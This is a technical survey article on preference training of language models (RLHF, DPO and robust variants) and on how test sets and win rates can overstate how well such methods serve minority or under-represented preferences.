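# Measuring how well preference-aligned language models serve under-represented preferences: test sets, win rates and misleading claims

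## Preference training and the preferences it leaves out

A preference-aligned language model is one that developers have trained, or steer while it generates, to produce responses people prefer. Most of the training data are comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This training gives chatbots much of their tone, length and formatting. But a limited set of people compare a limited set of answers, so some preferences hardly appear in the data. Researchers regularly publish methods that they claim serve those preferences too. Such claims need careful reading because "under-represented" has several meanings and the usual measurement, a win rate, tends to cover less than researchers claim.

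### From comparisons to an aligned model

The standard procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. Next, they collect human comparisons of responses and use them to train a reward model, which scores responses to prompts. Finally, they sample responses from the language model, score them with the reward model and train the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. RLHF is now part of a longer process that also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method for tasks where a program can check the answer. This leaves preference training with matters like style and emphasis, where two people can reasonably want different things.

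A comparison yields a choice and no score, so developers need a rule that links the two. The usual one is a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses and $r$ is the score. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises that to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change them. To fit the reward model, developers find the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

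As Zhang and Ranganath (2025) point out in *Preference learning made easy*, if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that they prefer A to C about 78% of the time, whatever they would actually choose. The model also cannot reproduce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, no matter what scores it assigns. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) traces such cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

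Developers can use a reward model to train a language model or to choose among its outputs. Reinforcement learning trains the model to maximise the expected score minus a penalty. The penalty is $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and it keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. Best-of-$k$ selection generates $k$ candidates from the unchanged language model and keeps the one with the highest score.

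Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution, $\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Solved for $r$, this gives $\beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula the prompt term cancels, which leaves a loss that developers can minimise directly on the comparisons:

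$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

DPO is simpler to run, but it still fits one score to everyone's choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO replaces an explicit reward with an implicit one and provides no theory of whose preferences count.

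### Why a single score follows the majority

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, illustrate the trouble with three users and two responses, B and C. Users 1 and 3 prefer B. User 2 prefers C, say because B is long and User 2 likes short answers. (Wang and colleagues make C the longer one, which looks like a slip, since it would give User 2 a reason to pick B.)

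B wins two of the three pooled choices. The Bradley-Terry fit matches that share when $r(B) - r(C) = \log 2$, about 0.69, so the reward model scores B above C for every user. If these are the only two candidates, best-of-k selection always returns B to User 2, and reinforcement learning pushes in the same direction. More data from the same three people would not help, because the reward model receives only the prompt and the response, with no information about the user. User 2's choice is often discarded before fitting begins. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes merging several annotators' labels by majority vote as standard practice, and a vote turns this two-to-one split into a win for B.

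*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a single reward model is fitted to an average of the groups' preferences, weighted by each group's share of the data. The researchers used GPT-4 to simulate annotators from two groups with different preferences, then trained a single reward model on the mixture at different ratios of users. When the groups were equal in size, the model predicted the choices of the group that would become the minority with 70.4% accuracy. This fell to 48.8% when the other group was twice as large, and to 42%, worse than chance, when it was ten times as large. Accuracy for the majority rose from 66.8% to 71.6% over the same range. Most of the minority's loss had happened by two to one, which is not an extreme imbalance. The decline might well be gentler among real people, because the groups were simulated and each had a single shared taste.

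The rule that the majority wins is exact only for a single pair of responses. With more responses, the result depends on how each one compares with all the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that a pooled Bradley-Terry reward ranks responses by Borda count, the average probability of beating the alternatives, if data are unlimited and every pair comes up equally often. Suppose the example also includes responses A and D. Users 1 and 3 rank the four B, C, A, D, and User 2 ranks them C, A, D, B. B gets two votes in three against each rival, an average of 0.67. C gets one vote in three against B and every vote against A and D, an average of 0.78. The fitted reward therefore puts C first, although two of the three users prefer B to C. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result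 that RLHF does respect pairwise majorities under a different assumption, that a single evaluator labels each comparison. The choice of which responses to compare can therefore decide which group loses, and it is not always the smaller one.

Preference comparisons also don't record how strongly people care about their choices. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly from high-income families. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so training makes the chatbot mention it less. The data counts each group's choice equally, although the majority gains only a slightly tidier answer and poorer students lose information they need to afford college. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) describes the target of such training as a "mythical" representative user. It measures the resulting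 loss as distortion, which is the best average utility any policy could reach divided by the average utility the trained policy reaches.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a result that developers cannot recover the groups afterwards from anonymous pairwise comparisons, and that annotators would have to rank three or more responses at a time. Chakraborty and colleagues separated their two simulated groups using only pairs, but they had recorded which annotator made each choice and used that record to sort the annotators.

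### Preferences as directions

Wang and colleagues take a different route and stop compressing every judgement into one number. Their reward model returns a score for each attribute of a response, $r(x,y) = (r_1, \dots, r_k)$, for instance helpfulness and verbosity. They describe a user by a preference direction $v$, a list of weights on those attributes, scaled so that the squares of the weights add up to one. The projected score

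$$v \cdot r(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

then expresses how well the response suits that user. The developers write $v$ into the model's instructions and train the model to produce responses with a high projected score at that $v$.

In an invented example with scores out of 100 for helpfulness and verbosity, in that order, response B scores (70, 60) and response C scores (60, 40). Users 1 and 3 care only about helpfulness, so their direction is (1, 0), and B beats C by 70 to 60. User 2 also wants brevity, so their direction is (0.8, −0.6), with a negative weight on verbosity. B then gets 0.8 × 70 − 0.6 × 60 = 20 and C gets 0.8 × 60 − 0.6 × 40 = 24, so the ranking reverses although the attribute scores are the same. With two attributes, a direction can be written as an angle, $v = (\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$, and in this example the ranking flips at about −27°.

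The projected score is only as good as the reward model that supplies the attributes. Wang and colleagues concede that a biased reward model could pass on or amplify its bias during training. A weighted sum also describes some preferences poorly. A user who wants no medical advice under any circumstances has a threshold in mind, which a weighted sum does not capture because it lets more of one attribute make up for less of another.

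### Three senses of "under-represented"

Researchers call a preference "under-represented" when few people hold it, when few training examples express it (however many people hold it), or when it lies outside the range of attribute weights that developers used in training. They often don't specify which they mean.

*Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the range sense as the "preference coverage gap", the set of all directions farther than some small distance $\epsilon$ from every direction in training. The definition doesn't depend on how many people hold a preference, so a direction in the gap might suit one user in a thousand or half of all users.

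*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that a preference can be popular but rare in the data. It reports a survey of 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose between responses to everyday chatbot prompts, which the researchers had curated to express opposite poles of a value dimension, such as traditional against secular-rational values, or "survival" values (economic and physical security) against self-expression. Choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all the answers leaned secular and self-expressive, and only 41% of the human scores fell within the range of the models' scores.

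This matters for training because developers usually draw the responses that annotators compare from such models. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses to a prompt in the ordinary way, only 15% of the sets, averaged across models, contained a traditional response, and 30% contained a survival one. An annotator who preferred traditional responses therefore usually had none to pick, and the comparisons could not record that preference. Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values at once raised the shares to 60% and 53%. These percentages are approximate because a GPT-4o judge classified the responses, with 80 to 91% accuracy on the labelled human-study responses, but the imbalance is too large for the judge's errors to explain.

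Directional Preference Alignment, the method of Wang and colleagues, is an example of the range sense on its own. They trained on directions from pure helpfulness to an equal weighting of helpfulness and brevity, and on none that favours length. They reasoned that helpfulness and verbosity rise together, so a model trained for helpfulness already tends to run long. A preference for long answers is therefore outside the trained range, though they also note that human raters sometimes favour the longer of two equally good answers. A group can also be rare among users but well represented in the data. If a tenth of users share a preference and the developers recruit half of their annotators from that tenth, the reward model trains on something like the one-to-one mixture of Chakraborty and colleagues, where the reward model predicted both groups' preferences about equally well.

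A claim that a method succeeds in one sense of "under-represented" therefore needs further argument before it can be extended to the others. A method that works for an unusual weighting of helpfulness and brevity does not necessarily serve religious users, or students who need the Pell Grant, any better.

### Level, gap and gain

"Robust to under-represented preferences" can mean that a system has a high level, a small gap or a positive gain on those preferences. The *level* is how well a system serves a given preference. The *gap* is how far that level falls short of the level for common preferences. The *gain* is how much a method improves on a baseline, the system it is compared with, for the same preference.

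Gaps between users are hard to interpret unless their scores share a common scale. In the worked example, User 1's best response scored 70 and User 2's scored 24, but the difference of 46 means little because the direction (1, 0) allows scores from 0 to 100 and (0.8, −0.6) allows scores from −60 to 80. Chakraborty and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing each group with itself. Their "alignment gap" is how far the shared model falls short of the best model for a group, measured by that group's own reward. Another option is to divide each score by the best attainable score, if that can be estimated.

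Most studies report a win rate rather than a level or a gap. A judge, either a person or another language model, sees one response from each of two systems and decides which better fits the stated preference. The win rate is the share of these comparisons that one system wins. Zhang and Ranganath define it as the probability of being preferred, averaged over prompts, the model's responses and the responses of a baseline, which they call the "anchor". They prove that, apart from rescaling the probabilities, it is the only evaluation that agrees with the preference data and also weights prompts and responses by how often they occur. This is a good reason to use win rates, but the same model will have a different win rate against a different baseline.

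A win rate against a baseline therefore measures only gain over that baseline. Suppose a baseline serves a common preference at 80% of the best attainable level and a rare one at 40%. One method raises the rare preference to 46% and leaves the common one at 80%, so the gap shrinks from 40 to 34 percentage points. Another method also raises the rare preference to 46% but raises the common one to 90%, so the gap grows to 44 points. Both methods still serve the rare preference badly, and if they give the same responses for it, their win rates on it are identical.

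In Mao and colleagues' headline result, their method won up to 69% of comparisons at directions they call under-represented, against the same language model choosing the best of five candidates generated at the target direction. Training can also make a model worse for a minority. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a model with a single reward on ten-to-one mixtures, and it won only 45 to 46% of comparisons for the minority against the model they had started from. They used 50 test prompts, so any one of these figures could be noise, but the minority's win rate was below half in all three of their datasets.

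## Test sets that shift preference weights or group proportions

To report a win rate on an under-represented preference, researchers need a test set that includes it. Many use a controlled shift, in which they choose the preferences in training, then test on others that differ by a known amount. This takes few resources, and the researchers know exactly what the model trained on. But the shift may hardly change which responses are best, or may not resemble any way in which people differ.

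### Choosing directions outside the training range

Directional Preference Alignment (DPA) is a useful example because Wang and colleagues state which directions they trained on. They used two attributes, helpfulness and verbosity, each scored from 0 to 100, and drew training angles uniformly between 0° (helpfulness only) and −45° (equal weight on brevity). In each round after the first, they took five directions per prompt, generated 16 responses for each direction and kept the response with the highest score along that direction. They fine-tuned the model on these responses and put the direction in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message.

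Any angle outside that range can be used to test preference shift. Its distance from training is the number of degrees to the nearer end of the range.

| Test angle | Direction (helpfulness, verbosity) | Position | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90° | (0, −1) | 45° outside | Brevity and nothing else |
| −60° | (0.50, −0.87) | 15° outside | Brevity more than helpfulness |
| −37° | (0.80, −0.60) | Inside | Helpful answers, kept short |
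| 0° | (1, 0) | At the edge | Helpfulness only |
| 15° | (0.97, 0.26) | 15° outside | Helpful answers, slightly longer |
| 45° | (0.71, 0.71) | 45° outside | Length as much as helpfulness |

User 2 from the earlier example, who wants helpful but short answers, is inside the range. A user who wants helpful but long answers, at (0.80, 0.60), is 37° outside it. To test the model on this second user, the researcher writes the new direction into the system prompt in the same format as in training, changing only the numbers.

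The researcher must also confirm that the candidates include responses that win only outside the training range. In the earlier example, response B scored (70, 60), response C scored (60, 40), and the ranking flipped at −27°. B beats C at both 0° and 45°, so with only these two candidates a model can pass the 45° test by preferring B, as it learned to do at 0°. A long response at (68, 90) would overtake B above about 4°, and a terse one at (25, 10) would overtake C below about −49°.

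A researcher can check this by generating a varied pool of candidates for each prompt, scoring them, and counting the prompts on which the winner at the test direction differs from every winner inside the range. Ordinary sampling may not provide enough variety. Wang and colleagues faced a similar problem in their first round, when they had no model that could follow a preference direction. They trained one with SteerLM, an earlier method in which the user asks for particular attribute scores, and generated 80 responses per prompt across different combinations of scores. If a researcher drops prompts that lack a distinct winner, the win rate describes only the remaining prompts, so readers need to know how many were dropped.

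### When an angle is not a distance

The distances in the table apply only to a model that trained on directions from −45° to 0°. Zephyr-β's developers trained it with ordinary DPO from the same starting model as DPA, but its training included no directions. If a tester writes (0.80, −0.60) into its prompt, that direction is no closer to its training than (0.71, 0.71). Wang and colleagues gave Zephyr-β its usual prompt without a direction and compared its average scores with DPA's curve.

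Zephyr-β's training comparisons reflect some average preference, which a researcher could estimate by fitting attribute weights to the recorded choices. The researcher could then measure angles from that estimate, but DPA's range would not apply to them. The same caution applies when researchers run Robust Preference Selection (Mao and colleagues) on a model trained without preference directions.

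Angles also depend on the units of the scores. Suppose a developer records verbosity from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 100. User 2's weight on verbosity must then grow tenfold to keep the same ranking of responses, which moves the direction from −37° to −82° although the user's taste is the same. A claim that a method works "30° outside training" therefore means little without the reward model and its scales.

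### Shifting the blend of rewards

Instead of giving the model a direction, researchers can train it on one blend of rewards and score its responses on another. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, did this with two emotions. They trained a classifier to score how much anger or fear a text expresses and defined the reward as

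$$r_\alpha = \alpha\, r_{\text{anger}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{fear}}$$

They labelled pairs of responses at $\alpha = 0.1$, so fear dominated. They then trained GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) on these labels and tested it at other values of $\alpha$. They also ran a version that multiplies the two rewards, each raised to the power of its weight, instead of adding them.

Their methods train against a worst case. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss on the training data. A distributionally robust version minimises the highest average loss on any data distribution within a set distance $\rho$ of the training distribution $P^o$:

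$$\min_\theta \; \max_{P:\, D(P, P^o) \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim P}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

One variant, KLDPO, approximates this by weighting each training comparison in proportion to $e^{\ell/\tau}$, where $\ell$ is its current loss. At $\tau = 0.1$, a comparison whose loss is 0.1 higher gets 2.7 times the weight. The other, WDPO, adds a penalty when small changes to an example would change the loss a lot. KLDPO can only help preferences that appear in the data, because it reweights existing comparisons. It can help rare preferences because the model tends to get those comparisons wrong, which raises their weights.

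Xu and colleagues found that DPO's performance fell as the test blend moved from fear towards anger, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable and beat DPO under the shift. But the model gives the same responses at every test blend, and only the scoring changes with $\alpha$. If the score is the average reward under the additive blend, the curve is a straight line between the model's fear score and its anger score. A model that averages 0.9 on fear and 0.1 on anger drops from 0.82 at $\alpha = 0.1$ to 0.18 at $\alpha = 0.9$. One that averages 0.5 on both stays at 0.5 at every blend. The second model looks robust, but its flat curve comes from serving the common preference less well. It might also have learned less from the labels, so the model before preference training belongs in the same plot.

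For a more realistic test, Xu and colleagues used ArmoRM, a reward model that scores 19 attributes. They trained a small Llama model on three equally weighted pairs of attributes in turn, such as truthfulness and complexity, and evaluated each result on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, honesty and ArmoRM's overall score. Both robust methods beat DPO on all five measures for every training pair. Xu and colleagues describe three of the five measures as unseen in training, but their list of pairs shows that this is exact only for correctness with helpfulness. For truthfulness with complexity, all five are unseen. Unseen measures can also overlap with the trained attributes, because a more correct response will often be more helpful too, so a gain on every measure may show that the responses got better in general.

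They also report results on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of capability benchmarks. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, KLDPO raised the instruction-following score from DPO's 0.62 to 0.75 and the mathematics score from 0.03 to 0.22, but lowered a reasoning score from 0.44 to 0.36. These benchmarks don't involve a change of preference, so the results aren't evidence about preference shift. Much of KLDPO's lead on them may also come from a DPO run that went badly. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, trained the same model with DPO on ArmoRM labels and reached 75.4% on the instruction-following test and 19.5% on the mathematics test, close to KLDPO's results, though the comparison is rough because the training procedures differ.

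### Shifting the mix of groups

A blend of two rewards represents one user with mixed tastes, while a mix of groups represents many users with different tastes. A model can do well on an even blend of anger and fear without pleasing anyone who wants only one of them. Changing the group proportions changes how much each group counts in the result but leaves each user's preferences the same.

Jian and Yang distinguish three levels of shift. A group-level shift changes the proportions of the groups, a prompt-level shift changes what users ask, and a preference-level shift changes which response is better for the same prompt. Their method, TPO, has a component for each. It gives more weight to groups with high loss, as the earlier group robust preference optimization does. It also trains on slightly perturbed prompts and allows for some share of the labels that may be wrong.

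Jian and Yang built their test from short social-media texts that express emotions. The first four tokens (words or parts of words) of each text served as a prompt, and a language model wrote eight completions. The completions with the highest and lowest rewards, weighted 0.2 for anger and 0.8 for fear, formed a training pair. Because the texts came with no user groups, Jian and Yang sorted them into six clusters by similarity, which made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data. The group test gave the clusters equal shares, the prompt test replaced at most one word in each prompt with a synonym, and the preference test reversed the weights to 0.8 for anger and 0.2 for fear. A combined test applied all three changes.

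The results below are for Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model. Each cell gives accuracy in choosing the higher-reward response, first on average and then for the worst cluster.

| Test | DPO | WDPO | TPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 86.9 / 77.8 | 84.9 / 84.1 | 87.0 / 85.1 |
| Group | 81.8 / 76.2 | 82.7 / 78.9 | 84.6 / 81.7 |
| Prompt | 83.2 / 77.0 | 85.1 / 82.2 | 85.5 / 82.6 |
| Preference | 82.9 / 78.2 | 84.0 / 81.5 | 85.4 / 82.3 |
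| Combined | 82.6 / 76.4 | 84.2 / 78.8 | 85.3 / 79.9 |

TPO leads in every row, but the preference test looks much milder than its design suggests. Although reversing the weights turns the preference direction by 62°, DPO's average accuracy falls by only four points. If DPO is equally accurate on all pairs under the training weights, the whole drop could come from the preferred text changing in about one pair in twenty. The drop is probably small because even a weight of 0.2 on anger trains the model to prefer an angry text to one with neither emotion, which is enough to get most test pairs right.

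The worst-cluster figures are unreliable. Changing the proportions of the clusters should not change accuracy within any of them, so the worst cluster should score about the same in the first two rows. WDPO's worst-cluster score falls by 5.2 points, probably because the two tests drew different pairs, so a difference of a few points between rows may be due to chance.

WDPO's advantage also depends on the model. It beat DPO in all four shifted tests on Qwen, but Jian and Yang found that on LLaMA-3.2-1B its average accuracy was lower than DPO's in all four shifted tests and in the unshifted test.

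### Label noise is not a minority preference

Another common test flips some of the training labels, so that the rejected response becomes the chosen one. Researchers then check how well the model still matches the original preferences. If a share $q$ of labels originally favours response A and each label flips with probability $\eta$, the share after flipping is

$$q_\eta = (1-\eta)\,q + \eta\,(1-q)$$

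Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, used this formula to test DPO-PRO, a method that trains on each pair against the worst case within $\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$ of the recorded share $q$. At $\rho = 0.1$, this margin falls from 16 percentage points for an even split to 9 points when 90% agree and zero when everyone agrees.

They trained Phi-3-mini, a small model, at three noise levels and compared its responses with the preferred responses in the dataset. Each cell gives two win rates in per cent, the first judged by a reward model and the second by GPT-4o-mini. Dr.DPO is an earlier method for noisy labels.

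| Method | No flips | η = 0.3 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 29.8 / 43.8 | 28.2 / 36.2 | 21.8 / 27.0 |
| Dr.DPO | 29.4 / 44.9 | 29.1 / 38.8 | 21.4 / 25.5 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.6 / 43.2 | 27.8 / 35.2 | 22.0 / 28.8 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.2 / 40.3 | 27.0 / 33.5 | 24.1 / 28.0 |

Kim and colleagues write that DPO-PRO wins at every noise level when the reward model is the judge, but at 0.3 it loses to both rivals. When no labels are flipped, the two judges give conflicting results on whether it helps. It wins clearly only at 0.6, and "noise" is an odd name for that condition because flipping 60% of the labels reverses the majority preference. If 80% of labels originally favour A, only 44% do after flipping, so the training data favour the wrong response. A method can then do better by learning less from the labels. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since the win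 rate judged by the reward model starts lowest there and falls least.

In a second test, models wrote scoring rules for a maternal-health programme. DPO-PRO's win rate rose from 35.3% without noise to 63.9% with 30% of the preference labels flipped. Robustness to noise might explain a small fall in win rate, but not a rise of 29 percentage points, so these results are probably unstable.

Neither test measures how well a method serves a minority. If 20% of annotators always prefer the opposite of what everyone else prefers, their labels change the pooled data just as a 20% flip rate would, and the formula above describes both cases. But a noise test scores the model against the majority's original preferences, so a perfect score means that the dissenting labels had no effect, even if they came from real people. Unlike random flips, the dissent of real minorities clusters on certain topics,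 because they agree with the majority about many things. A record of who labelled what could reveal this pattern.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a different team from DPA's developers, test a noise-correction method called UDPO in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*. They flipped 0%, 20% or 40% of the labels in a dialogue dataset and a summarisation dataset, then had GPT-5 compare each trained model with its starting point. On the dialogue data with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, DPO's win rate fell from 85.4% with no flips to 69.8% with 40% flipped, while UDPO's fell from 90.8% to 85.6%. This is a strong result against random errors, but Dr.DPO did better on summaries with 40% of labels flipped, with a win rate of 82.9%, compared with UDPO's 77.2%.

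UDPO does this by changing how much each comparison counts. Let $\Delta$ be the model's score for the recorded winner minus its score for the loser. The loss is

$$-\log \frac{e^{\Delta} + a}{e^{\Delta} + 1}, \qquad a = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

where $\eta$ is now the developer's guess at the noise rate, and $a = 0$ gives ordinary DPO. Take a comparison that the model gets badly wrong, with $\Delta = -4$. Ordinary DPO pushes the model towards the recorded choice with a strength of 0.98 out of a possible 1. With the noise rate set to 20%, UDPO pushes with a strength of 0.05. A careless click then does little damage, but so does a considered judgement from someone whose taste the model hasn't learned. KLDPO does the reverse and gives such comparisons extra weight, which could help a minority but also amplifies mistakes.

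If 80% of the labels for a single pair of responses favour B and 20% favour C, ordinary DPO fits the 80:20 split. UDPO, set to a noise rate of 20% or more, trains the model as if everyone preferred B. Wang, Liu and colleagues confirmed this behaviour in a synthetic experiment with $\beta = 0.5$ and a starting model that gave both responses equal probability. Under those conditions, ordinary DPO would still produce C about one time in 17, while UDPO would drive C's probability towards zero. How much UDPO harms the minority depends on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, ordinary DPO already makes B about a million times as likely as C, so UDPO can lower C's probability only slightly further.

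This harm is an inference from the loss. Wang, Liu and colleagues measured overall win rates, without separate results for annotators who disagree with the majority. Jian and Yang's experiments provide slightly more direct evidence. Across five tests on each of two base models, Dr.DPO's worst-cluster accuracy was below ordinary DPO's in eight of the ten cases. This evidence is weak because the clusters group similar texts, not people with similar tastes, and because Dr.DPO was also worse on average on the Llama model.

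The results for TPO's separate components give better evidence that wrong labels and changed preferences are different problems. The component that allows for wrong labels, used alone on Qwen, raised average accuracy under the preference shift from DPO's 82.9% to only 83.3%. The component that perturbs prompts raised it to 85.0%.

The best-performing method also depends on which labels are flipped. When Jian and Yang flipped labels at random, rDPO, a method designed for random flips, performed best. When they flipped the pairs with the largest reward differences, TPO performed best at higher flip rates. Results on random flips are therefore a poor guide to how a method will handle systematic disagreement, such as a minority's.

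### Checks for a shifted test set

A test of shifted preferences needs, at minimum, a documented training distribution, and small errors can make that documentation useless. Wang and colleagues tested DPA on 2,000 prompts at ten preference directions, printed as running from (1, 0) to (0.71, 0.71). Taken literally, every direction after the first rewards length and falls outside the training range. More likely they dropped a minus sign, in which case all ten directions were inside the range, the test involved no preference shift, and DPA's main result is about familiar preferences rather than new ones.

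Researchers also need an in-distribution control, a test on the same preferences as in training. In Jian and Yang's results for Qwen, TPO's lead over DPO on the worst cluster fell from 7.3 points with no shift to between 3.5 and 5.6 points in the shifted tests. Its lead in average accuracy rose from 0.1 points to between 2.3 and 2.8. Only the average therefore supports a claim that TPO helps specifically when preferences change.

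Testing at several distances from the training preferences shows whether performance declines gradually or collapses just outside the training range. If the prompt specifies the preference direction, 15°, 30° and 45° are separate tests because the model can respond differently to each. If the model is scored on additive blends but the prompt doesn't specify the blend, the results at two blends determine all the others, so testing more adds no information. In both cases it helps to report how many test pairs have a different winner than they would under the training preference, since those are the pairs the model has to get right.

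The shifts should also go in more than one direction. For DPA, a shift towards length is probably easier than an equal shift towards brevity, since helpful answers already tend to be long. Testing only one direction could therefore make the model look robust or fragile, depending on which one the researcher picked. Both Xu and colleagues and Jian and Yang trained mainly on fear and tested shifts towards anger. Running the same experiments from anger to fear would show whether their gains depend on which emotion is already easier for the starting model to write.

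## Test sets built from the preferences of real and simulated people

A controlled shift shows how a model handles preferences that a researcher has written down. To find out whether the model serves real people, researchers need those people's own choices, or simulated choices that resemble them. Even a large and varied group of annotators can fail to reveal a rare preference if none of the responses they see appeals to the people who hold it, or if the test never separates those people's choices from everyone else's.

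### PRISM: many people with a few conversations each

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Their UK and US samples roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender. Elsewhere, the researchers set quotas so that a few countries with many Prolific workers would not dominate. Each participant filled in a survey about their background and what they want from a chatbot. The researchers then asked them to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial where they live.

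In the first turn, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the participant's question, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The ratings were recorded as scores from 1 to 100, which show how much better a participant found one answer than another, though two people may give different scores to answers they like equally. In later turns, both answers came from the model that the participant had rated highest. Those answers were more alike and their scores were closer together, so participants' preferences can differ less in a test set with many later turns.

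Participants in different places ranked the 21 models differently. One Llama model ranked seven places lower among participants in Asia than it did overall, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of this may be noise, since rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied a lot. Kirk and colleagues simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. Panels of 100 white participants appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, but worse for non-white participants. In the US sample, even the most popular model was a participant's top choice only 45% of the time when it was among the first four answers.

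PRISM has little data on each person, with a median of six conversations, and usually only one person rated the answers to a given prompt. If two participants prefer different kinds of answer, it may be because they asked different questions. Kirk and colleagues partly addressed this problem by finding prompts that several people had asked independently, such as "Does God exist?", which came from both religious and irreligious participants. People who asked the same question still disagreed about the answers.

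### Giving minority preferences something to choose

Zhang and colleagues had found that ordinary sampling seldom produces a traditional answer, and they tested how this affects training on PRISM's prompts. They replaced the human choices with those of a GPT-4o judge that always picked the response closest to one value, as if every annotator held that value. They then trained Llama models on these choices and measured how often the trained model expressed the value more strongly than the original model.

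They ran this with three sets of candidates: four ordinary samples from one model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and four deliberately varied answers that one model wrote together. The table gives win rates in per cent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model after DPO.

| Target value | One model, ordinary | 21 models, ordinary | One model, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 51.0 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
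| Traditional | 49.8 | 52.9 | 81.6 |
| Self-expression | 59.0 | 61.5 | 87.1 |
| Survival | 58.1 | 60.0 | 85.2 |

With ordinary candidates, the model barely learned the traditional preference, although every training label followed it. Adding 20 more models did little to help.

Varied candidates did not always improve the win rate. When Zhang and colleagues steered the smaller Llama model towards survival values with examples in its prompt, varied candidates gave a win rate of 42.8%, below the 49.4% from the 21-model set. The same judge labelled the training data and scored the results. This is fair for comparing sets of candidates, but a win rate of 82% shows that the model learned what this judge calls traditional, and religious users might disagree with the judge.

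Zhang and colleagues then used varied candidate answers to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons. The 3,603 paid annotators came from the same five countries as the team's separate survey of 15,000 people. In the first turn, annotators chose among three answers written to differ in values and one ordinary Llama answer. They were instructed to follow their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English.

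The median annotator made 67 comparisons, against 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same responses, so researchers can see how people split over identical answers. PRISM, however, covers more countries and records how strong preferences are. Both datasets rely on people who do paid online tasks, whose tastes may differ from those of other people where they live.

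Varied candidate answers make a test set less like ordinary use. A reward model that picks the traditional answer from a varied set can recognise one, but the chatbot it trains, or whose outputs it selects, must also be able to write one.

### What each held-out split tests

Once the comparisons exist, researchers keep some out of training and test on those. What they hold out determines what a good score means.

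| Held out | What a good score supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Single comparisons | The model predicts more choices by the same people | It may have memorised the responses |
| Whole prompts or turns | Preferences carry over to new questions | Whether it works for new people |
| Whole topics | Preferences carry over to new subjects, say from cooking to religion | Whether it works for new people |
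| Whole users | It works for new people from the same population | Whether it works for unusual people |
| Whole groups | It works for people unlike those in training | Which difference between the groups mattered |

Single comparisons are the weakest unit to hold out for testing. A participant who picks one of four responses creates three comparisons with the same winner, so if two are in the training data and the third is in the test set, the model may get the third right by remembering the winner. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* by holding out whole turns of Community Alignment conversations and whole prompts in their simulated data.

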